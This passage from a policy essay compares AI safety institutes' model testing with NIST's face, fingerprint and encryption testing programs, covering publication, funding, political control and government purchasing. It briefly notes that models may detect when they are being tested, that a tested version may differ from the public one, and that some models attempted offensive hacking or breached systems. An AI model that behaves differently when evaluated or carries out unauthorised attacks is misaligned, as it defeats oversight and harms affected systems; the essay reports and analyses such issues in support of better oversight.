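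The closest equivalent to testing a car on a real road is testing a model on real use. In December 2025 OpenAI described a method that takes past conversations with users, strips out identifying details, removes the last answer and has a new model write its own. The new model gets a request that a real person made, so it has few clues that it is being tested. This works for conversation but less well for agents. A tester can't let an untried model delete real files or send real emails, so the tester has to imitate the tools, and the imitations give the model clues again. The method also depends on records that only the developer holds. An institute could have the developer run the procedure on cases that the institute picks at random, and check a sample of the results itself.

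A check after release should also repeat some of the institute's pre-release tests. If the public model behaves differently from the one the institute examined, the cause may be an innocent update, a safeguard added late, or a special version made for the test. The institute can't tell which from the difference alone, but it can ask the developer, as California's regulators kept asking Volkswagen. Volkswagen answered honestly only when the certificates for its next year's cars depended on it, and neither the British nor the American institute has anything comparable to withhold.

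## Who publishes the results, who pays, and who controls the tester

An evaluation institute with no certificate to withhold can still publish what it finds. Publication is also the only pressure that NIST's face test puts on developers. NIST posts each developer's error rates on a public website, under the developer's name and next to its competitors' rates. It notifies the people who signed the agreement, but the agreement doesn't let them comment on the results before publication or delay their release.

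Because NIST updates the report whenever an algorithm finishes testing, companies and officials have no launch date to argue about. Each edition is dated and earlier editions stay online, so readers can check a vendor's claim about where it ranked at a given time. Regular updates also make a halt obvious. The trade press covered the August 2025 pause because developers expect new results every few weeks.

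NIST withholds its working figures. In 2021 it told participants that it didn't intend to publish "pre-decisional" data from the tests, but warned that federal disclosure rules might force it to.

### How vendors advertise their scores

NIST requires a company that advertises its test results to print a disclaimer of endorsement beside them, but the agreement has no penalty for leaving it out.

In September 2025 ROC, the American company formerly called Rank One Computing, announced "record-setting results" in NIST's test. It ranked itself third in the world at 1:1 verification with border photographs and first among "Western" vendors. It also said the results confirmed its role as a strategic provider of trusted identity technology, which NIST doesn't measure. The announcement's text doesn't include the required sentence.

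ROC's figures are probably right, and anyone can look them up, but it chose its competitors to promote itself. Its charts show only Western vendors, a category NIST's tables don't have. ROC counted 24 photo sets in the evaluation. A company that can compare itself with the world, the West or the United States on each set has 72 chances to rank first, not counting speed, so dozens of vendors can truthfully announce a first place in the same month. NIST can't prevent this by publishing all the results, but doing so lets a skeptical buyer see how selective a claim is.

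The disclaimer matters more for things NIST never examined. In late 2018 Ever AI announced that it had the highest accuracy of any American company in the 1:1 test and had tied for first worldwide on "wild" images, which are ordinary pictures not taken for identification. Its chief executive, Doug Aley, said the evaluation made it "the de facto leader of mission-critical face recognition in the US", according to Biometric Update's *Ever AI touts position as Western alternative for AI face recognition*. Aley also praised the diversity of its training data.

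Millions of the faces in that data came from users of Ever, a photo storage app that the same company ran. In January 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, announced a settlement with the company. The FTC said the company had misled users about face recognition in the app and had kept the photographs of people who had deactivated their accounts. The settlement required the company to delete those photographs, along with the models and algorithms it had developed with users' pictures.

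A compiled library doesn't reveal what its developer trained it on, and the agreement doesn't require the developer to disclose it. So even if NIST's measurements were accurate, a buyer would have been wrong to treat the ranking as general approval of the software. NIST could fix part of this by requiring developers to state where their training pictures came from and publishing the answers. The FTC could then pursue false answers. The company, now called Paravision, still ranks near the top of NIST's tables.

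Frontier AI developers also mention government tests in their system cards. A reader who learns that the British institute tested a model before release could easily conclude that the institute approved it, though the institute has no power to approve models. A standard disclaimer would help a little, but it would be harder to enforce than NIST's, because NIST could refuse a company's next submission. An institute that needs the model more than the developer needs the score can't credibly make that threat, so it would protect itself better by publishing its own summary on release day.

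### Agencies that pay and vendors that pay

Companies pay nothing to enter NIST's face recognition test. Federal agencies that use the technology, mainly the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security, sponsor the test, and the photographs come from government operations. NIST therefore loses no income when it publishes a bad score, and a university group can enter on the same terms as a large company.

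The drawback of this arrangement is that the sponsors' needs shape the test. All six photo collections in the 2021 search test came from police or immigration work. Banks that compare selfies with driver's licenses and shops with ceiling cameras don't sponsor the program, and their problems have received much less attention. A sponsor may also have bought one of the systems under test and not want it to do badly. NIST's rule of publishing every result is a good defense against pressure to hide a bad one, because a sponsor would have to ask for an exception that hundreds of developers could notice.

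Voting machine manufacturers choose and pay the private laboratories that test their machines. Until the mid-2000s, an association of state election directors approved the laboratories, which tested machines against voluntary federal standards and kept their reports confidential. The Election Assistance Commission, which Congress created in 2002, reviewed the laboratories before taking over their approval. It found that Ciber, a Colorado company that had tested the software in most of the country's voting machines, was not following its own quality-control procedures and couldn't document that it had carried out all the required tests.

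In the summer of 2006, the commission barred Ciber from approving new machines but didn't announce it. Americans voted in that November's congressional elections on machines whose software Ciber had approved, and learned of the decision only in January 2007, from *The New York Times*. By then, an outside reviewer had criticized Ciber's test plans to New York State, which had hired the laboratory to test its new machines.

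Under the program that followed, NIST checks whether each laboratory is competent, the commission accredits it, and the commission publishes the test plans and reports. Manufacturers still pay for the testing. In October 2008 the commission suspended a second laboratory, SysTest, after NIST suspended its accreditation, and reinstated it the following year. The new supervision evidently worked better, since it caught the problem and the public heard about it at once.

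The manufacturers that paid Ciber had no reason to complain about a missing test, and nobody else could see its reports. This doesn't prove that their money caused Ciber's failures, because a laboratory can keep bad records whoever pays it.

Stronger evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their emissions. In an experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues studied 473 factories. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accuracy.

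Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for smoke particles. The researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a dirty factory as clean, and the factories responded by polluting less. Both groups of auditors came from the same profession, so the difference came from the way the researchers chose, paid and checked those under the new system. The experiment changed all three at once, though, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

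The government does more of the checking in cryptographic testing. The vendor picks and pays an accredited laboratory, but NIST and its Canadian partner review the laboratory's report before they issue a certificate, and NIST charges the vendor a fee for this. A lenient laboratory would have to get its report past these reviewers. The review also creates a queue, which in recent years has kept vendors waiting more than a year and has led agencies to run software that has not yet been validated.

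Vendor-funded certification also hides failures. If the laboratory finds a fault, the vendor can repair it or give up. NIST publishes only the certificates, so a buyer can't tell whether a module passed on its first attempt or its fourth. NIST's face recognition test, by contrast, records each attempt under its own number.

The British and American AI institutes are publicly funded, so they are closer to the face test than to the voting machine laboratories. Developers don't pay them, but they do provide access to unreleased models, which an institute can't buy. A tester that relies on this access has a reason to avoid offending the companies. The government that funds the tester also has an interest in which findings are published, and this became a problem for the American institute in 2026.

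### The American institute in 2026

In April the White House removed CAISI's director, Collin Burns, four days into the job. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the decision partly to the administration's hostility toward Burns's former employer, Anthropic. CAISI still released an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, on May 1. Also in May, the Commerce Department deleted the part of its website on CAISI's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, without explanation.

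In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. *The Wall Street Journal* reported this on June 9, a week after the president ordered the classified hacking benchmark. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials behind the halt, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays the *Journal*'s account. Some officials thought the president's order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

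Some reports still came out. CAISI (2026) finished an assessment of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, on July 8. It judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released, with hacking abilities similar to those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Later that month, UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. They found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive hacking.

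Meanwhile, CAISI kept testing frontier models but no longer published reports on them, two people familiar with its work told Transformer. There is a fair reason to treat open-weight models differently. Anyone can download one, so a report on it discloses no company's secrets, and firms deciding whether to install it need the warning. But when NIST tested SenseTime's face algorithms after the Commerce Department had blacklisted the company, it put the results in the same table as other vendors'.

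Members of both parties asked for publication to resume. On June 26 Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Budd argued that open findings help the whole field, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe products. He supported the National Security Agency's role in testing and asked the administration to let CAISI publish too, "to the extent possible".

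On August 13, Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, asked the commerce secretary for specific justifications of the leadership changes, the removal of the documents on testing agreements and the block on reports, and set a deadline of September 1 (Khanna, 2026). By then Chris Fall, who followed Burns, had resigned after three months, and the director of NIST was also acting director of CAISI.

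Khanna added that the reports on Chinese models also covered less than before. CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing findings on whether the models repeat Communist Party propaganda or censor answers, although under the administration's AI plan it was supposed to study this and publish as appropriate. If so, protecting American companies' secrets can't have been the only reason for the halt.

The White House treated the rules for its new tests in much the same way. On August 3, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems, an official said the administration had finalized the voluntary hacking tests. The official gave no immediate details about the metrics or how the results would be reported, according to Rozen (2026), *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*. The framework was still unpublished on September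 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

A coalition of groups from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the AI review framework (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). The companies that had already read it were mostly large, and the White House had largely left developers of open-source models out of the preview. Developers that know the rules can plan their releases around them, which gives them an advantage over smaller competitors that have to guess what the rules are.

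By September 3, the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued federal agencies over the framework (Hale 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The government soon sent it 132 pages, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found nearly all of the useful material blacked out. Deana El-Mallawany, the lead lawyer on the case, called secret criteria known only to a few powerful people "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse".

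The two sides reached an agreement in September. But the Office of the National Cyber Director later refused to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Even if the hacking tasks have to stay classified, an attacker would probably learn little from the rules on who takes part, how long a review lasts and who receives the results. NIST publishes such rules for each face test and withholds only the photographs.

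### Close to the White House

By November the institute had been renamed CAISSI. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House didn't answer specific questions about CAISSI.

Critics quoted in the story, which ABC News carried on November 8, worry that the administration could politicize judgments on subjects such as hacking and biological weapons, and that officials could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Even if officials falsify nothing, staff who know that an unwelcome report will go no further than one office may soften it or test something else.

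Others argue that closeness to the president could bring CAISI prominence and perhaps money. They have a real argument, because an independent tester is of little use if nobody consults it. When the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models earlier in the year, CAISI's director had reportedly been briefed on the models' technical capabilities, and its staff seem to have tested one of them days beforehand. But Transformer reports that the evaluations had little influence, and that the outcome came from a struggle among people who had influence with the president.

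The budget is very small for the job. Transformer puts it at about $15 million for 2026, counting the $10 million that Congress provided and half of a two-year, $10 million government loan. The British institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. By early November the closer relationship had produced neither a permanent director nor a larger budget, though the relationship was probably too new to judge.

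The defenders and the critics are partly talking about different things, because an official can be the first to read a report without being able to stop its publication. The FBI and the Department of Homeland Security pay for the face recognition test and use its results, and the public can read the same tables. The administration could give CAISI's findings more weight in its decisions and still let CAISI publish them, which would fully satisfy the defenders' argument and address most of the critics' worry.

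### What the British institute publishes

The British institute is also close to the center of government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. In September 2025 it took on an interim director who had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the electronic intelligence agency. It still publishes a good deal, including named results for closed models, such as how often Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 took over its simulated company network.

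The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also explains why it tests particular models. It reported hacking results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro by name, and said it had picked them because each was a candidate for the strongest open-weight model at hacking when it came out. It used narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty, along with simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. It also announced that it would test Kimi K3 on the same basis once the weights were public. Announcing tests in advance is useful because readers would know something was missing if a promised result never appeared.

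The institute's work on closed models also reaches the public through developers. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none from CAISI, according to Transformer. CAISI could have found less or told the developers less, or the developers could have left its findings out. Without reports from CAISI, outsiders can't tell which explanation is right. Developers also write the system cards, so they decide how to describe a fault and how prominently.

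The British institute publishes less fully than NIST, though. It decides which tests to write up and when to name a model. When it compared how long two models' safeguards lasted against its experts, it didn't name either model. The institute also sits inside a ministry that wants AI companies to invest in Britain and has signed cooperation agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. No law requires the institute to publish, so a minister could probably keep its results unpublished as easily as the White House did with American ones. British practice has been better in 2026 because ministers have behaved better, and a new government could change that.

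### Assessors from outside

The most developed American proposal, which Mingyan Liu wrote for the Federation of American Scientists, would add outside assessors to the classified hacking tests. Federally funded research centers would check the standard that the NSA's director both sets and applies, and cleared officials would still make the final decision. Liu compares this to FedRAMP, where outside assessors examine a cloud service before the government authorizes it. Liu also wants NIST to publish the missing criteria for "trusted partners".

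The centers are a good solution to the problem of vendors' money, and several already work with the agencies that run the benchmark. But those ties are also a weakness, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the assessors. The NSA itself sponsors one of the centers Liu names, the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses. A mathematician there might usefully catch a scoring mistake, but could hardly assure the public that the NSA's director had applied the standard fairly to a company that was politically out of favor. A center with a different sponsor would be better for that.

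Older programs separate the roles in a way that could suit AI. For cryptographic modules, NIST writes the detailed requirements and takes part in the final decision, but a private laboratory does the measuring, and the decision must be based on its written record. In the face test, NIST measures error rates and others decide what rate is acceptable. The hacking benchmark could copy either pattern. For example, CAISI could run the tests and record the scores while the NSA set the threshold. An official who wanted to approve a favored model regardless of its results would then have to contradict another agency's figures.

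According to Transformer, the proposed AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI's role into law and raise its budget to $20 million, the most that House budget rules allowed. A larger draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would authorize $100 million and move CAISI out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. Some lawmakers have discussed putting it in the Department of Energy, State or War instead, because Commerce's job is to promote growth, which can conflict with finding fault in a growing industry.

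Moving the center wouldn't have prevented what happened in June, because the officials who stopped the reports worked for the White House, which can give orders to any of those departments. Writing the center's role into law would make the center harder to abolish but wouldn't by itself make it publish. Congress would also need to require a report on every completed evaluation by a fixed date, with a classified annex for details that would help attackers. An administration could still delay reports, but that would be a violation of the law rather than just a departure from past practice.

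The larger bill would also have the center license private organizations to audit AI models. Developers would have to use a licensed auditor but wouldn't have to follow its recommendations. If each developer picks and pays its own auditor, the arrangement will have the same weakness as the one in Gujarat. Having only a few very large customers would make it worse, because an auditor that lost Google or OpenAI would have few others to turn to. The center could collect a fee from each developer, assign the auditors itself and repeat a sample of their tests. Repeating tests requires access to the models and staff who know how to run them, and a budget of $20 million wouldn't pay for that for many developers.

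## How test results enter government purchasing

A test result can reach a government buyer as advice, a place on an approved-products list, or a condition of purchase. US programs use all three. Conditions of purchase have the most force but also involve by far the longest wait.

### Advice: boarding a plane by face

Outside states such as Virginia, almost no buyers are required to follow NIST's face recognition results. NIST sets no pass mark, and a federal agency may buy one of the lowest-ranked systems. Purchasers make the test matter by writing it into contracts, as the customer who asked Amazon about testing Rekognition had found. But a contract that requires only participation ignores most of the information in the results, since even the lowest-ranked vendor meets that requirement.

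Test results are most useful when the test resembles the buyer's own problem. In late 2018 the United States began a pilot in which passengers leaving the country look into a camera at the gate. The system searches earlier photographs of the people booked on that flight. A match replaces the boarding pass and, for visa holders, records their departure. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 7* (Grother, Hom and colleagues, 2021) simulated this process with support from US Customs and Border Protection.

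NIST built 567 simulated flights of 420 passengers each. Everyone on a flight had travel documents from the same region, which makes passengers harder to tell apart than on a mixed flight. The galleries held photographs that border officers had taken when the travelers entered the country, and the searches used 132,931 photographs from real departures. NIST set each algorithm's threshold so that only one in 3,333 people who weren't on the passenger list would match somebody who was.

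With one earlier photograph per passenger, the best algorithm, from VisionLabs, missed 0.13% of travelers and boarded 428 of the 567 flights without missing anyone. With an average of six earlier photographs per passenger, it boarded 545 flights without missing anyone, and 18 developers had algorithms that recognized more than 99.5% of travelers.

The border agency could compare these figures with its own supplier's. NEC provided the face matching that the United States was using, and its best algorithm from 2018 missed 1.29% of travelers with one photograph each. On a plane with 420 passengers, staff would check about five people by hand, compared with about one person every two flights with the VisionLabs algorithm. NEC's software was more than two years old by then, and NIST assumed the company had improved it since.

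NEC's 2018 algorithms were at first the most accurate in NIST's mugshot searches, and they were still in the top five in 2021. But a 2018 Microsoft algorithm was more accurate on the lower-quality departure photographs. A border agency that chose its supplier from the mugshot results would therefore have bought a less accurate algorithm for its gates.

In 2007 Congress set a target of verifying 97% of travelers' departures. That allows 12 or 13 misses on a flight of 420, and almost every algorithm in the simulation did better. An official who checked only whether a system met that target would have had no reason to look for one with a tenth of the errors. Grother and colleagues told buyers to write contracts that let them replace the algorithm as better ones appear, taking speed, stability and cost into account.

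The simulation addressed the border agency's problem, but it had limits as advice. NIST's photographs had no record of the camera, place or time, so NIST couldn't reconstruct real flights. NIST also didn't test the agency's own system. The authorities had planned to give NIST their actual images and the algorithm they were using, but the plan fell through in 2019 and 2020, partly because of the pandemic.

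Accuracy also stopped being much help in choosing among the best algorithms. With several photographs per passenger, the top eight missed between 0.02% and 0.07% of travelers, which is a range from one passenger every 12 flights to one every three or four. Some travelers, such as first-time visitors, have no earlier photograph, and staff have to check them by hand whichever algorithm the agency buys. When scores are this close, other factors decide the choice, and here the vendors' national origins and trade restrictions mattered a lot. VisionLabs began in Russia. The best algorithm for a busier checkpoint, with 42,000 people in the gallery, came from the Chinese company CloudWalk, which the Commerce Department had put on its export blacklist in 2020.

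### A place on the list: fingerprints on identity cards

A federal employee's identity card holds templates of two fingerprints. Each template lists the positions and angles of the minutiae, the points where a ridge ends or splits. When the employee puts a finger on a reader at another agency, that agency's software makes a new template and compares it with the one on the card, which a different company's software may have made years earlier. The two programs may place the same point slightly differently, or one may record a point that the other misses. *Biometric Specifications for Personal Identity Verification* (Grother, Salamon and Chandramouli, 2013) explains that accuracy therefore depends on which programs are paired, and that the card's specifications limit the errors allowed when different companies' products are used together, to keep out badly made ones.

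NIST's MINEX test enforces those limits. According to NIST's *Ongoing MINEX FAQs*, the 2004 test found a group of eight template generators and six matchers that all worked with one another. From April 2006, a newcomer had to work with every product already in the group. NIST's *MINEX III Compliance Guidelines*, updated in May 2026, keep that rule. To comply fully, a product must meet these conditions, among others:

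- Every compliant matcher must recognize the new product's templates, and the new matcher must recognize every compliant product's templates. In each pairing the FNMR may be at most 1% at an FMR of 1%, using two fingers.
- The company's matcher must also recognize its own templates with an FNMR of at most 2% at an FMR of one in 10,000, using one finger. An FMR of 1% would be far too loose for a real door.
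- The company must have submitted the product within the past five years, and each company may have only two products in the group.

NIST allows no weak pairs because each one would lock some employees out of some buildings. Under this rule, a new company fails if one old matcher reads its templates badly, even if the old matcher is at fault. The five-year limit helps by keeping the oldest software in the group from affecting the results indefinitely, though NIST waived the limit for some products from the earlier version of the test until their makers submitted new ones.

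MINEX also publishes error rates, including those of products that fail. In NIST's November 2026 results, the best matchers failed on about 0.0007% of two-finger comparisons, about 1,400 times below the limit. The pass mark still keeps out defective products but no longer separates good ones from excellent ones, so buyers who want to compare those can use the published error rates.

The White House budget office had told agencies to buy only products that complied with the federal card standard, according to the *Suppliers Handbook* of the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for the whole government. Products that passed NIST's validation also had to pass GSA's own evaluation to get on its Approved Products List. In 2007 Benini counted twenty product categories on the list, including fingerprint template generators, in *The biometric backbone of the FIPS 201 ID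 card program*.

The list no longer has a category for fingerprint software, but MINEX still determines whether that software complies with the card program. GSA's *FIPS 201 Evaluation Program* page says the agency dropped some kinds of testing because they were redundant or because the products had become stable, ordinary commercial goods.

The products that remain on GSA's *FIPS 201 Approved Product List* are mainly door systems and blank cards, with only five approved cards, three of them from IDEMIA's range. GSA removed nine card listings on July 1, 2024, stating that their certificates from the federal encryption testing program had become "historical". The removals closed the ordinary way to buy those cards. Agencies that still need them can buy them until June 30, 2027, but only if the agency's chief information officer signs a memo that accepts the security risk and sets out a plan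 for moving to compliant cards.

### A condition of purchase: encryption

The Cryptographic Module Validation Program tests encryption products against a federal standard called FIPS 140. Federal agencies have to protect sensitive information with validated modules, so a company that wants to sell them encryption needs a certificate. After the laboratory hired by the vendor has sent in its report and paid NIST's fee, the module waits until government reviewers have time for it. The reviewers send questions, and if the answers satisfy them, NIST issues the certificate.

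A certificate is active for five years and then becomes historical. NIST tells agencies not to put modules with historical certificates into new systems, though they may still buy them for existing ones. Nobody can use a revoked certificate to show compliance. The analyst firm ABI Research estimates in *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* that getting a certificate, including preparation, takes 18 to 30 months and costs more than $200,000.

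Modules have spent most of that time at NIST waiting. NIST publishes the status of modules under review, and the research project sec-certs saves the list every day. Its records for one Amazon module and one Intel module show how the time was spent.

| Module | Waiting for review | Under review | Questions and answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, May 2025 to June 2026 | 329 days | 25 days | 23 days | 377 days |
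| Intel, June 2025 to May 2026 | 250 days | 50 days | 41 days | 341 days |

The queue for FIPS validation was already about 7.5 months long in May 2013 and 10 months by that October, when a government shutdown closed the validation office, according to SafeLogic's *The Post-Shutdown FIPS Validation Queue*. In the early 2020s NIST also replaced FIPS 140-2 with FIPS 140-3. Vendors had to have their products retested under rules that were new to everyone, and by February 2024 NIST had validated only 19 modules under the new version, according to Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue*.

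NIST then offered interim certificates to vendors whose modules had been in the queue since before 2024. Reviewers checked these modules less strictly, and the certificates lasted two years instead of five. *Final call to submit for interim validation*, by the testing laboratory atsec, describes the result as reduced assurance. By spring 2025 NIST had processed more than 147 of these modules, according to atsec's *Highlights from ICMC 2025* (2025). The first certificates would have started to expire in mid-2026, returning some of the review work to NIST.

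NIST's longer-term remedy is automation. Laboratories would submit their evidence in a fixed machine-readable format, and software would check it for gaps before a person reviewed it. In a status report, Celi, Calis and colleagues (2026) describe the more ambitious goal of tools that organizations could use to test their own products and report the results directly to NIST. That could shorten the process by months, but it would also make testing less independent of vendors. NIST would then need to repeat a sample of the tests itself, for the same reason that Gujarat's auditors needed checking.

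The queue seems to have shortened. FedRAMP counted 285 modules in active review in July 2026, and NIST's *Modules In Process List* had 181 on November 26, though the two may have counted slightly differently. Of the 13 modules waiting for review on the November list, nine had been waiting for less than a month. *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP* (Archer, 2026) reports that SafeLogic's newest module reached NIST on May 19. By mid-November it was at the question stage, which Amazon's module had taken almost a year to reach.

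Some of the waiting may only have moved to the review stage. Several modules on the November list had been "under review" since August, and one since July 30, far longer than the 25 days that review took in Amazon's case.

### September 2026

Under NIST's rules, agencies could accept modules validated under FIPS 140-2 through September 21, 2026. After that date, every remaining certificate became historical, even if the module worked perfectly. The validation queue had not cleared by then.

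Officials had been preparing to soften the deadline for some time. NIST told agencies to keep using the old modules in existing systems until replacements were available, and supported buying more of them for those systems. It warned that the choice of FIPS 140-3 modules might be limited for several years. FedRAMP let cloud companies whose new module was still in the queue either switch to it early or keep the historical one, but they had to record the gap as a risk in both cases. The Election Assistance Commission had to decide what to do about voting machines containing old modules, and its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) called the transition a challenge for its testing.

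The deadline applied in full only to new systems. This was probably the best available outcome, since a strict rule would have forced agencies to switch off encryption that worked. But each exception makes the certificate matter less. An agency that has recorded an unvalidated module as a risk and had no trouble will find it easier to do the same next time.

### A gate for models that change every few months

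Among the three US programs, faster results are less binding on buyers. In the face recognition test's early years, NIST often published a result about a month after a company submitted its software, and buyers didn't have to wait for it. An encryption vendor can wait a year for a result, and an agency building a new system can't lawfully ignore it.

Requiring a certificate before agencies can use a product, as the government does for encryption, would work badly for frontier AI. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models became available for government work in early August 2026, and by November the company's newest model was GPT-6.2 Astra. If the GPT-5.6 models had immediately joined a queue as long as Amazon's, they would have been certified in August 2027. Agencies would have spent that year using older models, or new ones under exceptions.

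A purchasing requirement that kept agencies a year behind the newest models could leave them with weaker protection. When the British institute compared two models released six months apart, the newer one's safeguards took far longer to break.

More staff would help, but even without any waiting, the review and questions would have taken about seven weeks for Amazon's module and thirteen for Intel's, which is close to the interval between model releases. Encryption reviewers also have a written standard to check a module against, and no written standard yet exists for what makes a model safe enough.

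A government could instead require developers to submit a model for testing before an agency buys it, without making the agency wait for the result. The contract would let the agency stop using the model if the result was bad. Face recognition buyers do something similar when they ask vendors to take part in NIST's test. This would have much of the effect of requiring a passing result before purchase, with little of the delay, but an agency would sometimes learn of a serious fault after its staff had started to rely on the model. Where that would be unacceptable, such as in running a power grid, it is reasonable to wait a few weeks for the result.

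### How the two governments buy frontier AI

In the summer of 2025 the American government began buying frontier AI on a large scale. GSA negotiated deals that let federal agencies use OpenAI's and Anthropic's products for $1 a year each, and Google's for less. The Defense Department signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. At $1 a year, an agency has little reason to compare products carefully, but the main cost comes after the introductory price ends, when thousands of employees are already used to one of them.

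Agencies usually get AI models through cloud services, and the main review of those services is FedRAMP, which examines how well they protect government data. GPT-5.6 became available to agencies through ChatGPT Enterprise, which FedRAMP had already authorized, weeks after one of the models had been involved in an autonomous digital attack (Kelley, 2026, *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*). This is consistent with FedRAMP's purpose, which is to authorize the service, but it means that a product authorized once can then deliver a succession of different models.

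A July 2025 executive order told agencies to buy only language models that followed "unbiased AI principles", which included ideological neutrality. GSA spent much of 2026 turning this into contract language. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to the draft, Will (2026) reported in August in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. The final clause took effect on October 19. It mostly drops the disputed phrase and instead requires "reasonable efforts" to make the model accurate, objective and open about uncertainty, according to Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

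The clause contains three provisions that a tester could use. Agencies may run automated assessments of the model for bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors determined by the Government", and they may suspend its use at any time. The contractor must report within seven days any material change that makes the model more biased, weakens its safeguards or worsens its performance.

The reporting duty depends on the contractor's judgment of what is material. An agency could check that judgment only if it had run the same test before and after the change, and most agencies lack the staff and test questions to do so. CAISSI has both, but Will's account of the clause mentions no standard test, pass mark or role for the institute. A model's CAISSI results currently have no formal weight in a federal office's decision to buy it, and since June 2026 the office could hardly look up a new result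 for an American model.

CAISSI has made one move toward advising buyers. In October 2026 it and Scale AI released DualChem, a benchmark meant to help agencies judge the risks of models in chemistry (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). Like the test the border agency got in 2021, it starts from a question agencies have. But Scale has a commercial interest in the AI industry, since it sells training data to AI developers and Meta bought 49% of it in 2025.

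Britain buys AI in a more piecemeal way. Civil servants use Humphrey, a set of in-house tools that run on models from several American developers. In October 2025 the Ministry of Justice agreed to give 2,500 staff ChatGPT Enterprise, and in January 2026 the government chose Anthropic to help build an assistant for job seekers on GOV.UK, its main website. No published British purchasing rule appears to require a result from the AI Security Institute for any of these arrangements. Officials may well ask their colleagues at the institute for advice, and in a small government that advice could matter more than a rule, but a losing bidder would have no way to find out what it was.

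### When the tester's government is also the customer and the promoter

The British science ministry contains both the AI Security Institute and the digital service that runs GOV.UK, so in the job seekers' project the ministry was Anthropic's tester, customer and promoter at once. The US Commerce Department contains CAISI and also runs a program to promote exports of American AI.

These roles conflict most when a test finds something bad. A report that a model's safeguards are weak would embarrass the department that had just bought it for thousands of staff, and would give foreign competitors an argument against it. Publishing the report late, or leaving out the model's name, would be enough to avoid this without anyone ordering the tester to change a figure. CAISSI's silence on American models in 2026 fits this pattern, though it has other possible explanations.

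A government can also use its purchasing power against a vendor. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The dispute, which was about contract terms, went to court. Under the GSA clause, an agency that wanted to drop a vendor could cite an assessment of "other factors". If that assessment was confidential, nobody outside could tell whether the model had really done badly.

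A test can be credible even when the same government runs it and buys the products. The sponsors of NIST's face recognition test are also among the main users of its results, yet vendors from countries on bad terms with the United States have ranked first. NIST has kept the process honest through its rule of publishing every result.

The MINEX rules would be easy to borrow for AI purchases. A vendor whose fingerprint software loses its place knows which limit it missed, can see how competitors scored on the same measure, and may submit an improved version 90 days after its last submission. GSA could promise that, before suspending an AI model for poor results, it will tell the vendor the name of the test, the model's score, the scores of the other models on contract, and when the vendor can try again. In an emergency, an agency could still act at once and publish the figures afterwards.

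## How test results enter law

The government can relax its own purchasing rules when they become inconvenient, as it did with the encryption deadline of September 2026, but only a legislature can change a statute. What lawmakers write about a test therefore has to make sense for years. Some statutes order a government laboratory to run a test, and others make a company's right to sell depend on a test that already exists.

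### An order to measure

Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act in October 2001, six weeks after the September 11 attacks. One provision gave the attorney general and the secretary of state, working through NIST, two years to develop a technology standard for checking the identity of visa applicants and of visa holders at the border. The Act didn't specify a product, a test or an accuracy figure. NIST describes the provision as a mandate to measure the accuracy of biometric technologies, and it ran the 2002 Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) with other agencies to fulfill that mandate.

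NIST designed that test around the questions a border agency would have. It measured for the first time how accuracy falls as the database grows, and studied differences by age and sex. One experiment used a watch list of 3,000 people. In the larger part of the test, each system had to make at least 15,555 comparisons a second without human help, about 21 times the rate the 2000 test required.

At a false match rate (FMR) of 1%, the best face recognition systems in the test recognized about 90% of people in indoor photographs but only about half of them outdoors. In early 2003 NIST recommended using fingerprints as well as faces at the border. When the new entry system opened in January 2004, officers took two fingerprints and a photograph from each visitor.

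A pass mark in the Act would probably have done harm. Lawmakers in 2001 had no good basis for choosing one, and a mark that no face system could meet might have ended the work early. Because the Act gave the order to an agency and didn't name a program, NIST could later redesign and rename the test without an amendment. The Act helps explain how the large tests began, but NIST kept testing long after the two years were up because other agencies kept paying for it.

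### Virginia's ban and the lobbying against it

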